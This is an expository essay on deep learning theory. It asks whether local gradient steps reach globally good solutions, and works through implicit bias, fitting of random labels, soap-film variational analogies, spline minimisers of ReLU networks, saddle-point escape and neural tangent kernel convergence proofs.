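# Whether gradient-based training reaches globally good solutions from local updates

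## What training optimises and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A network that classifies images takes the pixel values of a picture, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. It repeats this over several layers to produce one score per category, and its answer is the category with the highest score. Training is the search for weights that give the right answers on a fixed collection of examples, the training data. Almost all training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the current error fastest.

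Trained networks often have useful properties that the error measure does not include. They correctly classify images that were not in the training data, and some compute a compact general rule that covers every possible input. Deep learning theorists have not settled how reliably small local corrections lead to such results, or what explains the cases where they do.

### One gradient step

Let θ stand for the full list of weights. The training loss L(θ) is the average error of the network over the training data. Its gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. A gradient step replaces θ by

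θ − η ∇L(θ),

where η, the step size or learning rate, is a small positive number. Suppose a model has a single weight w and multiplies its input by w, and the only training example has input 1 and desired output 3. With squared error the loss is (w − 3)². At w = 1 the slope is −4, so a step with η = 0.1 moves the weight to 1.4, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56.

The step is local in the sense that this calculation uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights. If two loss surfaces coincide in a tiny neighbourhood of w = 1 and differ everywhere else, the step from w = 1 is the same on both, even if one has a far deeper valley at w = −50. The slope is only a rough guide even nearby. With η = 1.1 in the example above, every step overshoots, and the distance to w = 3 grows by a fifth each time.

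Practitioners usually estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples rather than computing it over all the data. This method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), makes each step take less compute but adds some noise. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, because it is easier to analyse.

Gradient descent stops at a stationary point, a setting of the weights where every slope is zero. This can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. A global minimum is a setting with the lowest training loss that the network can reach. The one-weight example has a single stationary point, which is the global minimum. Min, MacDonald and Vidal (2024) point out in *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent* that the loss surfaces of neural networks contain many stationary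 points above the lowest loss, where a local method might get stuck. They add that gradient descent from suitable random starting weights nevertheless tends to reach a global minimum in practice.

### Two questions inside the word "global"

Whether training reaches a global minimum depends only on the loss, so it is a separate question from whether the trained network is a globally good solution, meaning a function that is good as a whole in ways the loss does not measure. The most familiar of these is generalisation, which is accuracy on examples from the same source that were not used in training. Min and colleagues review the two questions separately, as does Zhao (2026) in *From Approximation to Emergence*, after first considering which functions a network of a given shape can represent at all.

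A small case is enough to pull the two apart. Take the cubic f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + w₃x³, which has four weights, and three training examples: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Suppose the rule behind the data is y = x. Every function of the form

f(x) = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

passes through all three points, because the added term vanishes at 0, 1 and 2. Each value of c therefore gives a global minimum with zero loss. At x = 3 these functions give 3 + 6c, which is correct for c = 0 and comes to 63 for c = 10. So training can reach the lowest loss and still deliver a useless function.

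Now suppose a measurement error turned the last example into (2, 2.3). The curve x + 0.15·x(x − 1) has zero loss on the new data and predicts 23.5 at x = 10, where the true value is 10. The line y = x has an average squared error of 0.03, so it is no longer a global minimum, even though it still matches the true rule everywhere.

The cubic is overparameterised, meaning it has more weights than it needs to fit the training data. A setting of the weights that fits every training example exactly is an interpolating solution, and an overparameterised model usually has infinitely many. They all have zero loss, so the loss gives no basis for choosing between them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, notes that large language models in many cases are not overparameterised, and for those models it is at best approximate to describe training as a choice among perfect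 fits.

### Where the preference comes from

Several solutions have the same loss, so something else must determine which one training reaches. Implicit bias is the part of that influence that comes from the training procedure itself rather than from a term in the loss. On the three clean points, gradient descent with small steps from all-zero weights converges to c = −1/7, the interpolating solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. The bias selects a definite solution here, but a poor one for this problem, since it predicts about 2.1 at x = 3 and about −93 at x = 10.

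Explicit regularisation is a preference that somebody builds into training on purpose. The standard example is weight decay, which penalises large weights. In its simplest form the designer replaces the objective L(θ) by L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of the extra term is λθ, so a gradient step now takes θ to

(1 − ηλ)θ − η ∇L(θ).

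Weight decay shrinks all weights by the same fraction at every step and then applies the usual gradient update. The steps are as local as before, but the objective now penalises large weights, so small weights in the finished network cannot be attributed to local updates alone. When a paper reports a surprisingly simple trained network, it therefore matters whether weight decay was used.

A well-chosen penalty can do better than the implicit bias. Wilson uses a polynomial in which the penalty on the weight of xʲ is γʲwⱼ² with γ greater than 1, so that higher powers are penalised more heavily. With γ = 10 and an overall strength low enough to keep the fit to the three clean points nearly perfect, this penalty brings c to about −0.01 and the prediction at x = 3 to 2.94. The result is close to the straight line because the penalty was designed to favour straight lines.

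Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, distinguish regularisation from implicit bias by their effects. Regularisation gives up some fit to the training data in return for simplicity, while implicit bias breaks ties among models that all fit perfectly. (Many papers call the latter "implicit regularisation".) A very weak penalty, like the one on the polynomial, falls between the two, since it breaks ties but barely reduces the fit. It is still explicit, because it is written into the objective.

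### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much a low training loss can explain in a real network. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs and 10,000 held-out ones in ten categories. They replaced every training label with a random category, so a picture of a ship might be labelled "frog" and no pattern connected pictures to labels. They trained the same networks on the true and on the random labels, with the same form of SGD and the same step-size schedule.

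Two of the networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, convolutional networks that apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The other two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with one and three hidden layers of 512 units each. All four had between 24 and 35 weights per training image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for networks trained without weight decay or data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images).

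| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: new images | Random labels: training | Random labels: new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

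Random guessing among ten categories is right 10 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues' networks took longer to fit random labels than true ones, but only by a small constant factor. When only a fraction of the labels were randomised, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and their error on new images rose steadily with that fraction. They even fitted images of random noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20 per cent accuracy on the training set and 0.11 per cent on new images.

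Local steps found such weights surprisingly easily. Their existence is no surprise, because Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, with the label treated as a single number, that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as in the smallest network in the table.

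Explicit regularisation does not explain the good results on true labels either, though its contribution varies. Weight decay and random cropping together raised the small Inception network's accuracy on new images from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. On ImageNet, accuracy rose much more, from 59.80 per cent with no regularisers to 77.84 per cent with data augmentation, weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training). Even 59.80 per cent is far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. Regularisers also do not reliably prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18 per cent of the random labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

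The network trained on random labels failed on new images because such labels leave nothing to learn, not because the optimiser was at fault. Both runs used the same architecture, number of weights and optimiser, and both reached near-zero training error, yet accuracy on new images was 86 per cent with the true labels and 10 per cent with random ones. Those shared factors therefore cannot fully explain accuracy on new images, and a complete explanation must also include the data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that a proof that the optimisation method converges may give no insight into generalisation.

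Classical learning theory guarantees that error on the training data is close to error on new data when the class of possible functions is small and simple enough. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that this guarantee does not apply even if we count only the functions SGD can reach, rather than all those the network can represent. If the reachable class were that simple, networks trained on random labels would have shown high training error, but they fitted those labels almost perfectly.

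Wilson accepts the result and denies that it calls for new theory. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method that can amount to a model with infinitely many weights, reproduces the pattern on CIFAR-10: it fits partly random labels without error and still does reasonably on new images. He also points to a bound that is decades old. Fix a prior P before seeing the data, that is, a weight P(h) for every function h in a countable collection. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every such h satisfies

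error on new data ≤ training error + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n],

where n is the number of training examples and errors run from 0 to 1. If the prior favours functions with short descriptions, a trained network that compresses into a small file gets a useful guarantee however many weights it has. Wilson cites a bound of this family that puts the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 at no more than 16.6 per cent.

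Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem. They know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of a single function to generalisation without such an assumption. Wilson seems right that the random-label result is compatible with old mathematics. But the bound applies to a trained network, whichever optimiser produced it, so it does not explain why gradient descent found a compressible function when incompressible ones fit just as well. Wilson's polynomial example does not explain this either, because its preference for simple functions is written into the objective.

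### Which good properties are at issue

"Good" needs unpacking before anyone can test it. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, list what theorists have credited to optimisers (low norm, low rank, large margin, flatness) and ask whether the optimiser is needed at all. The properties that matter for the wider question are these:

- small norm: the sum of the squared weights is low;
- large margin: the training examples lie far from the boundary where a classifier's answer changes, after the weights are scaled to a fixed size;
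- low rank: a matrix of weights combines only a few independent directions;
- smoothness: the output changes gradually as the input changes;
- accuracy on new data;
- a single general rule, in place of many partial ones that each cover some of the inputs;
- agreement between runs: training from different random starting weights ends in the same function.

A solution with a larger norm can make fewer errors on new data. Zhang and colleagues computed the smallest-norm perfect fit to the MNIST handwritten digits twice, once from raw pixels and once after applying a standard image filter. With the filter, the norm rose from about 220 to 390, and the error on new digits fell from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent.

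## The comparison with variational problems

In some well-understood cases in geometry and physics, a purely local rule produces a shape that is good as a whole. The standard example is a soap film that spans two wire rings. Surface tension pulls on each small patch of the film, and the patch responds only to its immediate neighbours. The film still settles into a smooth, narrow-waisted tube that has less area than any slight deformation of it would have. This is a variational problem, in which the goal is to find the curve, surface or function that makes some total quantity smallest, or at least stationary. Parts of training correspond exactly to problems of this kind, and for one small class of networks the trained function solves one.

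### A soap film between two rings

Let two parallel rings of radius R face each other at a distance h. If r(z) is the film's radius at position z along the axis, and r′ is the slope of that profile, the film's area is

A = 2π ∫ r √(1 + r′²) dz.

Write F for the integrand r√(1 + r′²). If no small deformation changes the area to first order, the profile satisfies the Euler–Lagrange equation at every z:

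d/dz (∂F/∂r′) = ∂F/∂r.

This condition on a whole function corresponds to the condition that a loss has zero gradient. For a soap film, it requires zero mean curvature, so at each point the bending around the axis cancels the bending along it. The solution is the catenoid r = b cosh(z/b), where b is the radius of the neck, and it meets both rings when h = 2b cosh⁻¹(R/b).

The Euler–Lagrange equation guarantees only that a shape is stationary. A stationary shape is a global minimum if the total quantity is convex, meaning that its value for a weighted average of two shapes is never greater than the same weighted average of their values. The length of a curve y(x) between two points in a plane is convex, so the straight line, which satisfies the equation, is the shortest such curve. The film's area is not convex, and the equation has several solutions with different areas.

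Two catenoids fit between the rings when h is small enough, one with a wide neck and one with a narrow neck. Two separate flat discs, one in each ring, are also a stationary solution. The formula A = πb[h + b sinh(h/b)] gives these areas, in units of R²:

| Ring separation | Wide-necked film | Narrow-necked film | Two discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 R | 5.99 | 6.85 | 6.28 |
| 1.2 R | 7.00 | 7.21 | 6.28 |

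The wide-necked film has the least area at the first separation but more area than the discs at the second. With u = h/(2b), the separation in ring radii is h/R = 2u/cosh u. This ratio peaks at 1.3255, when u ≈ 1.200, and no connecting catenoid exists beyond that separation. The film and the discs have equal area when 2u = 1 + e^(−2u), which gives 2u ≈ 1.2785 and h ≈ 1.055 R. *Axisymmetric membranes with edges under external force* (Jia, Pei and colleagues, 2021) gives the same upper limit of 1.3255 ring radii. Between about 1.06 and 1.33 radii, the wide-necked film is therefore a local minimum but not the global one.

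Ito and Sato (2007), in *In-situ observation of a soap film catenoid*, tested which of the two a real film follows. They fixed rings to the tips of a slide caliper, pulled them slowly apart and filmed at 120 frames a second. The film kept its wide-necked shape until the separation approached 1.33 radii, although a film that always took the least possible area would have broken into discs at about 1.06 radii. It then passed for an instant through the narrow-necked shape and collapsed. Ito and Sato attribute the delay to an energy barrier, because any route from the tube to the discs first increases the area.

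The shape a film settles into therefore depends on where it starts, and small local adjustments do not carry it over a barrier to a better minimum. Two discs at a separation of 1.0 R also stay as they are, although a connecting film would have about 5 per cent less area.

A soap film's stability depends on the second-order change in its area, called the second variation, which the Euler–Lagrange equation does not include. *Perturbative stability of catenoidal soap films* (2012) determines stability from the sign of the second variation's lowest eigenvalue. For the narrow-necked film this eigenvalue is negative, so the film is unstable. Ito and Sato call this film a local maximum, which is correct if only the neck radius varies. But fine ripples always add area, so the film is a saddle among all deformations.

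Paths on a globe also show that a stationary solution need not be the best one. Two points on the equator, 60 degrees apart, are joined by a short path covering a sixth of the equator and a long path covering the other five sixths. A traveller on either path never turns left or right, so both paths satisfy the local condition for a shortest path. The long one is not even a local minimum, because bending it slightly towards a pole makes it shorter.

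### Minimisation inside the training procedure

A gradient step is itself the solution of a small minimisation. Replace the loss near the current weights θ by its straight-line approximation, and add a charge for moving away. The new weights are the v that minimises

L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(v − θ) + ‖v − θ‖² / (2η).

Setting the slope in v to zero gives v = θ − η∇L(θ), the usual update. The expression is convex in v, so this stationary point is its global minimum. In the one-weight example with loss (w − 3)², starting at w = 1 with η = 0.1, the part that depends on v is −4(v − 1) + 5(v − 1)², which is smallest at v = 1.4, as before.

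*Implicit Biases* (Montúfar, 2024), a set of lecture slides, uses this form to show that the measure of distance is a choice. For positive weights, one can replace the squared distance with an entropy-based distance. The step then multiplies each weight by exp(−η × slope), and in the same example the weight moves from 1 to about 1.49. Gradient descent is the version of this method that uses ordinary Euclidean distance.

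Solving each small problem exactly does not guarantee a solution to the large one, because the straight-line approximation is accurate only near the current point. At η = 1.1, each step minimises its own expression exactly, yet training on this example diverges.

The slope in each step also has a variational derivation. Training software computes it by backpropagation, a backward sweep through the layers, which textbooks usually present as repeated use of the chain rule. LeCun (1988), in *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Propagation*, obtained it instead from Lagrange multipliers, the classical tool for minimising under constraints. Treat the output xₖ of every layer as a free variable, and impose the network's equations xₖ = fₖ(xₖ₋₁, θₖ) as constraints. With one multiplier λₖ per layer and C for the loss at the last layer N, the Lagrangian is

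C(x_N) − Σₖ λₖ·(xₖ − fₖ(xₖ₋₁, θₖ)).

Setting the Lagrangian's derivative with respect to each λₖ to zero gives the network's equations, which are the forward pass. Setting its derivative with respect to each xₖ to zero gives the backward pass: λ_N = ∇C(x_N) for the last layer, and for each earlier layer, λₖ is λₖ₊₁ multiplied by the derivative of layer k + 1 with respect to its input. The derivative with respect to θₖ is then the gradient used in the update.

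A network with two weights is enough to check this. Let x₁ = w₁x₀ and x₂ = w₂x₁, with loss (x₂ − 3)², x₀ = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5. The forward pass gives x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. The multipliers are λ₂ = 2(1 − 3) = −4 and λ₁ = 0.5 × (−4) = −2. The slopes are λ₂x₁ = −8 for w₂ and λ₁x₀ = −2 for w₁. Differentiating (w₁w₂ − 3)² directly gives the same values.

The derivation shows exactly how to compute the slope at the current weights, but not where many steps lead. It can also suggest different algorithms. In *Backpropagation and Biological Plausibility*, Betti, Gori and Marra (2018) keep the weights, neuron outputs and multipliers as separate variables and search for a saddle point of the Lagrangian over all of them. They argue that this is closer to what a brain could do.

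A third correspondence concerns the end point of training. For a model that is linear in its weights, such as the cubic of the previous section, Montúfar states the known result that gradient descent, if it reaches zero loss, ends at the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights, even though the loss doesn't include this distance. The final weights satisfy the first-order condition for minimizing the distance among perfect fits, and because that problem is convex, the condition guarantees a global minimum. The cubic's c = −1/7 is the solution to such a minimum-distance problem.

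### Networks that fit splines

For networks with one input and one hidden layer, the comparison is literal, because theorists can write down a quantity that the whole fitted function minimises. Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which computes max(0, wx + b), and the network adds up these outputs, each multiplied by an output weight v. A unit's output is flat on one side of x = −b/w and sloped on the other, so it puts a kink in the function there, changing the slope by v|w|.

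Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, asked how small the weights can be for a given function f. They measure size by half the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the offsets b. Doubling w and b and halving v leaves the function unchanged, so the cheapest version of a unit balances the two weights. At balance, (v² + w²)/2 equals |v||w|, the size of the kink. The squared weights thus turn into a sum of kink sizes, and with unlimited units the lowest total cost of f is

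max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The first term measures total bending. The second accounts for overall slope, because a sloped line has no bends but still needs non-zero weights.

Savarese and colleagues prove that joining the data points with straight segments always achieves the smallest cost among perfect fits, given suitable slopes beyond the outermost points. Other perfect fits sometimes achieve the same cost. The table compares four functions that pass through the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3).

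| Function through the four points | Value at x = 1.5 | ∫ \|f″\| dx | ∫ (f″)² dx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight segments between the points | 0.5 | 2 | infinite |
| One unit, 2·max(0, x − 1.5) | 0 | 2 | infinite |
| Flat to x = 1, then (x − 1)² to x = 2, then straight | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| Natural cubic spline | 0.35 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The first three all have the lowest possible cost, 2, but make different predictions between the points. The single unit uses the fewest neurons and has a cost of exactly 2 when v = w = √2. A network that fits these data with the smallest possible weights could therefore implement any of the three.

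*Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (Parhi and Nowak, 2020) extends the idea to several inputs. It replaces ∫|f″| with a measure of total bending across all directions in the input space, and shows that a finite ReLU network plus a linear term is a minimiser among all functions with finite bending. The network needs at most N − d − 1 hidden units for N data points and d inputs. With one input, the theorem reduces to classical spline theory. *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) traces that one-input result to the 1970s and calls the solution a locally adaptive linear spline, a chain of straight segments with kinks where the data require them.

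These theorems describe the minimiser of a fit with a penalty on the weights, whichever method finds it. They do not prove that gradient descent with weight decay reaches that minimiser, and the penalised loss is convex in the function but not in the weights. Savarese and colleagues address this with a small demonstration, in which they fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units under a very weak penalty. Both runs reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but ended in visibly different functions. Networks with two to four hidden layers also found functions of minimal cost on the same points, though Savarese and colleagues call this result anecdotal.

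A theorem about what gradient descent itself reaches, with no penalty at all, comes from Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*. It applies in the kernel regime, where a network is so wide that its weights barely move and it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Let f₀ be the network's function before training. With n hidden units and small enough steps, training reaches zero loss, and with high probability the result lies within a distance of order 1/√n of the function g that passes through the data and minimises

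∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx.

Here ζ is a weighting that depends only on how the designer draws the random starting weights. The theorem holds if one first subtracts a suitable straight line from the data, and Jin and Montúfar show that it holds approximately without this step.

Training takes a linear model to the perfect fit nearest to its starting point, and a very wide network stays close to its own linear approximation. In a wide network with the paper's scaling, the hidden weights move so little that training effectively changes only the output weights. The kinks therefore stay where the random start put them, and training bends the function at x by changing the output weights of units whose kinks lie near x. If ten equal units share a bend, each changes a tenth as much as one unit alone would, and the sum of squared changes is a tenth as large. Curvature therefore takes a smaller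 sum of squared weight changes where the start placed many kinks. ζ measures the density of kinks, with extra weight for units that have steep input weights.

This also explains why the integral contains a square where Savarese and colleagues have an absolute value. Their minimiser can rebalance the two layers, which turns squared weights into kink sizes. In the kernel regime one layer is effectively frozen, so the squares remain.

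Starting weights drawn uniformly from a wide enough range make ζ constant across the data. If the network also starts as the zero function, the minimiser is the natural cubic spline, the curve that draughtsmen once drew with a flexible strip. With this initialisation, a very wide network trained on the four points above would predict about 0.35 at x = 1.5. If the starting weights and offsets are instead Gaussian with unit variance, ζ is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², so curvature at x = 2 is penalised 25 times as heavily as at x = 0. Jin and Montúfar prove that a designer can produce any such penalty profile by choosing the starting distribution, so the initialisation determines which functions count as smooth.

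In their description, after t steps the network approximately minimises the squared errors plus the same curvature integral multiplied by a factor proportional to 1/t. Early in training the curve is too smooth to follow small variations in the data, but it fits them more closely as training continues. Stopping early is therefore roughly equivalent to penalising curvature more heavily.

The spline theorem is the clearest case of local steps reaching a solution with a global description. However, Zhao cautions that a theorem for nearly frozen weights may explain convergence at large width without explaining how networks learn new internal features. And low curvature helps on new data only if the true function is smooth by the same measure.

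### Where the comparison fails

The principle of least action, where popular accounts of variational physics start, is an imperfect analogy for gradient-based training because it fixes the final position in advance. It selects, from all paths between a given starting position and a given final position, one that makes a total over the whole path stationary. Gradient flow is given only a starting position. It follows the slope from there, and a theory of training should predict where it ends.

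A frictionless ball in a bowl conserves its energy and rolls back and forth forever. Under gradient flow, by contrast, the loss decreases at the rate ‖∇L‖² for as long as the gradient is nonzero.

Frandina, Gori and colleagues, in *Variational Foundations of Online Backpropagation*, tried to close this gap for online training, which updates the weights after every example as the data stream in. They treat each weight as a particle of mass μ, take the loss as potential energy V and the motion of the weights as kinetic energy T, and form the action ∫ e^(βt)(T − V) dt. The Euler–Lagrange equation for each weight w, with dots for rates of change, is

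ẅ + βẇ + (1/μ) ∂V/∂w = 0.

The factor e^(βt) produces a friction term βẇ. If friction is strong enough to stop the motion between examples, each example shifts the weight by −1/(βμ) times its slope, which is an ordinary gradient step with learning rate 1/(βμ).

The algebra recovers the update, but the action needs a weight that grows exponentially with time. Frandina and colleagues solve the equation from the starting position and velocity alone, with no condition on the endpoint. They pose learning as minimising the action, but acknowledge that the solution is typically a saddle point. The variational form is therefore another way to write the same path, and it gives no independent reason to expect that path to end at a good solution.

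Full-batch training with small steps lowers one fixed quantity throughout, the training loss. There may be no simple second quantity that ranks the solutions that fit the data perfectly. For some problems of filling in missing matrix entries, no norm accounts for the solution that gradient descent reaches. When two networks train against each other, there may not even be a fixed quantity that falls throughout. This can happen in generative adversarial training, where one network produces fake images and the other learns to detect them. In the simplest example, one player adjusts x to lower the product xy while the other adjusts y to raise it. With infinitely small steps, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so the point (x, y) circles the origin at a constant distance. Because it returns to where it started, no fixed function of x and y can fall throughout the circuit. With steps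 of size η, every update multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + η², so the point spirals away from the origin, which is the only stationary point.

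## Why wide networks reach the lowest training loss

Zhang and colleagues used small local steps to train networks to almost zero loss, even on random labels, although a network's loss surface contains many stationary points with higher loss. Some theorists explain this by studying the whole surface and proving that, for certain networks, it has no place where training can get stuck. Others follow the weights from their random start and prove that the slope along that path stays steep enough for the loss to keep falling. Extreme width matters mainly in the second kind of proof.

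### Surfaces with nowhere to get stuck

Gradient descent succeeds if every local minimum is a global minimum and every saddle is strict, meaning that the loss curves downward in at least one direction there. At a strict saddle, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) has a negative eigenvalue.

*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proved that gradient descent has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle if the starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, the curvature of the loss never exceeds K in size, and the step size η is below 1/K. Near the saddle, each step multiplies the distance from it along a direction with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. This distance shrinks when λ is positive and grows when λ is negative, so gradient descent converges to the saddle only from points with no component along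 the directions of negative curvature. The set of such points has zero volume. With η below 1/K, each step is also a smooth one-to-one map, and tracing it backwards turns one zero-volume set into another. The result therefore holds for starting points across the whole space.

Lee and colleagues illustrate this with f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which has a saddle at the origin and minima at y = 1 and y = −1 on the line x = 0. Gradient descent converges to the saddle only from starting points where y is exactly zero. But from (1, 0.001) with step size η = 0.1, it still passes close to the saddle. It is at about (0.03, 0.02) after 33 steps, and y passes 0.5 only at about step 67. The theorem gives no general bound on how long such delays can last.

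Saddles in networks usually form curves, because scaling up one layer and scaling down the next often leaves the function unchanged. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers: Non-Isolated Critical Points and Invariant Regions* (2016) extends the result to these non-isolated saddles.

*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) studies deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers. Such a network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, so a single matrix could compute the same function, but its loss is still non-convex in the weights. Kawaguchi proved that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of the squared error is global, at any depth and with any layer widths. *Deep linear neural networks with arbitrary loss* (2017) extends this result to other differentiable convex losses, provided the hidden layers are wide enough.

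Depth can make saddles slower to escape. In linear networks with one hidden layer, every saddle is strict, meaning the loss curves downward in some direction, but Kawaguchi showed that with two or more hidden layers some saddles have no downward curvature. With one weight per layer, for example, the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² has a Hessian at the origin with eigenvalues 2 and −2, while every second derivative of (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² is zero there. The three-weight loss still falls when all the weights grow together, but at first only in proportion to the cube of their size. If all weights start at 0.01, gradient flow takes about 2 units of time to bring them to 0.5 with two weights and about 49 with three. From 0.001, the times are about 3 and 499.

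Lee and colleagues' theorem does not cover saddle points that have no direction of negative curvature, and no version of it could cover all of them. For example, the function x³ has zero slope and zero curvature at x = 0. Gradient descent from any small positive starting point converges there, even though the function is lower at negative x.

For networks with ReLU units, Kawaguchi obtained the same results only by assuming that each path through the network switches on and off at random, independently of the input. In a real network, the input helps determine which paths are on. Kawaguchi also cites a 1992 result that training even a very simple network is NP-hard, so an efficient method that works for every network and data set is unlikely.

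### A steady slope gives a geometric fall

Training visits only a small part of the surface, so a proof can ignore the rest. Suppose again that the curvature never exceeds K. The descent lemma then guarantees a minimum fall in the loss at each step:

L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ) − (η − Kη²/2) ‖∇L(θₜ)‖².

The η term is the fall in loss under the straight-line approximation, and the η² term is the most that curvature can reduce that fall. The bracket is positive for step sizes below 2/K. In the one-weight example with loss (w − 3)², K is 2. At w = 1 and η = 0.1, the lemma gives a fall of 0.09 × 16 = 1.44, which exactly equals the actual fall from 4 to 2.56. At η = 1.1, where training diverged, the bracket is negative.

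The descent lemma alone does not prevent training from slowing down and stopping at a bad stationary point. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality does. For a loss whose lowest value is zero, it requires a number μ > 0 such that

½ ‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ L(θ).

The slope can then vanish only where the loss is zero. The inequality does not require convexity, and it allows a whole curved valley of global minima, which is what an overparameterised model usually has. Substituting it into the descent lemma with η = 1/K gives

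L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − μ/K) L(θₜ).

The loss therefore falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step. If μ/K is 0.01, it drops below 1/20,000 of its starting value after a thousand steps.

Network losses generally do not satisfy either condition everywhere. Min and colleagues explain that the proofs instead establish both conditions near the path that training takes.

### How a weight step moves the outputs

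Let Z be the list of the network's outputs on the n training examples, one number each, let Y be the desired outputs, and take the loss ½‖Z − Y‖². Write J for the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, with one row per example. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is Jᵀ(Z − Y). A gradient step therefore changes the outputs by

−η JJᵀ(Z − Y),

plus a remainder of order η². The n × n matrix H = JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its entry for examples i and j measures how much a correction for example j also moves the output on example i.

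Under gradient flow, the loss changes at the rate −(Z − Y)ᵀH(Z − Y). If the smallest eigenvalue of H never drops below some α > 0, this rate is at most −α‖Z − Y‖² = −2αL, which is the PL inequality with μ = α. The loss at time t is then at most e^(−2αt) times its starting value, so training approaches zero loss, the global minimum.

If H for two examples has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, an error of equal size and the same sign on both examples has eigenvalue 1.9, and an error of equal size and opposite signs has eigenvalue 0.1. If H stays fixed, gradient flow reduces the first error a hundredfold in 2.4 units of time and the second in 46. If the two inputs were identical, the off-diagonal entry would be 1 and the smaller eigenvalue would be zero. The second error would then never shrink, because a network gives the same output for identical inputs.

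H can also have a zero eigenvalue at bad weights, even when the data pose no difficulty. In the two-weight network with output w₁w₂, H is the single number w₁² + w₂², which is zero only at the origin, the saddle point.

### What extreme width secures

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units whose output is the sum of the units' outputs divided by √m. At the start of training, each entry of H is then an average over m randomly drawn units, so by the law of large numbers H approaches a fixed matrix H∞ as m grows. H∞ depends on the architecture, the training inputs and the distribution of the starting weights.

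H also barely changes during training, because small shifts across many units are enough to change the output. The output is the sum of the m units' contributions divided by √m, so shifting each contribution by 1/√m changes the output by 1. With 10,000 units, each shift is only 0.01.

The proof that the loss falls quickly assumes that the weights stay near their start, which they do only if the loss falls quickly. A bound on the distance the weights travel resolves this apparent circularity. While the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least α, the errors shrink at least as fast as e^(−αt), so the weights travel at most √Λ · ‖Z₀ − Y‖ / α, where Z₀ is the list of starting outputs and Λ is the largest eigenvalue of H along the way. This distance does not grow with m, but the distance needed to change H substantially does, so in a wide enough network the weights never travel far enough to violate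 the assumption.

Min and colleagues bound the smallest eigenvalue of H from below. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of H∞ is at least 2α. If random initialization and movement during training each shift H by at most α/2, its smallest eigenvalue stays at or above α throughout. The same reasoning applies to deep networks, though the required width is often exponential in the depth and polynomial in the number of examples.

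These widths far exceed those of ordinary networks. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) puts the width required by existing proofs for deep networks with standard scaling at order n², where n is the number of training examples. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, that is 2.5 billion units if the unstated constant is 1. Zhang and colleagues' network with three hidden layers fitted those images with 512 units per layer. Extreme width is therefore sufficient but not necessary for low training loss, and the theorems leave the success of ordinary networks largely unexplained.

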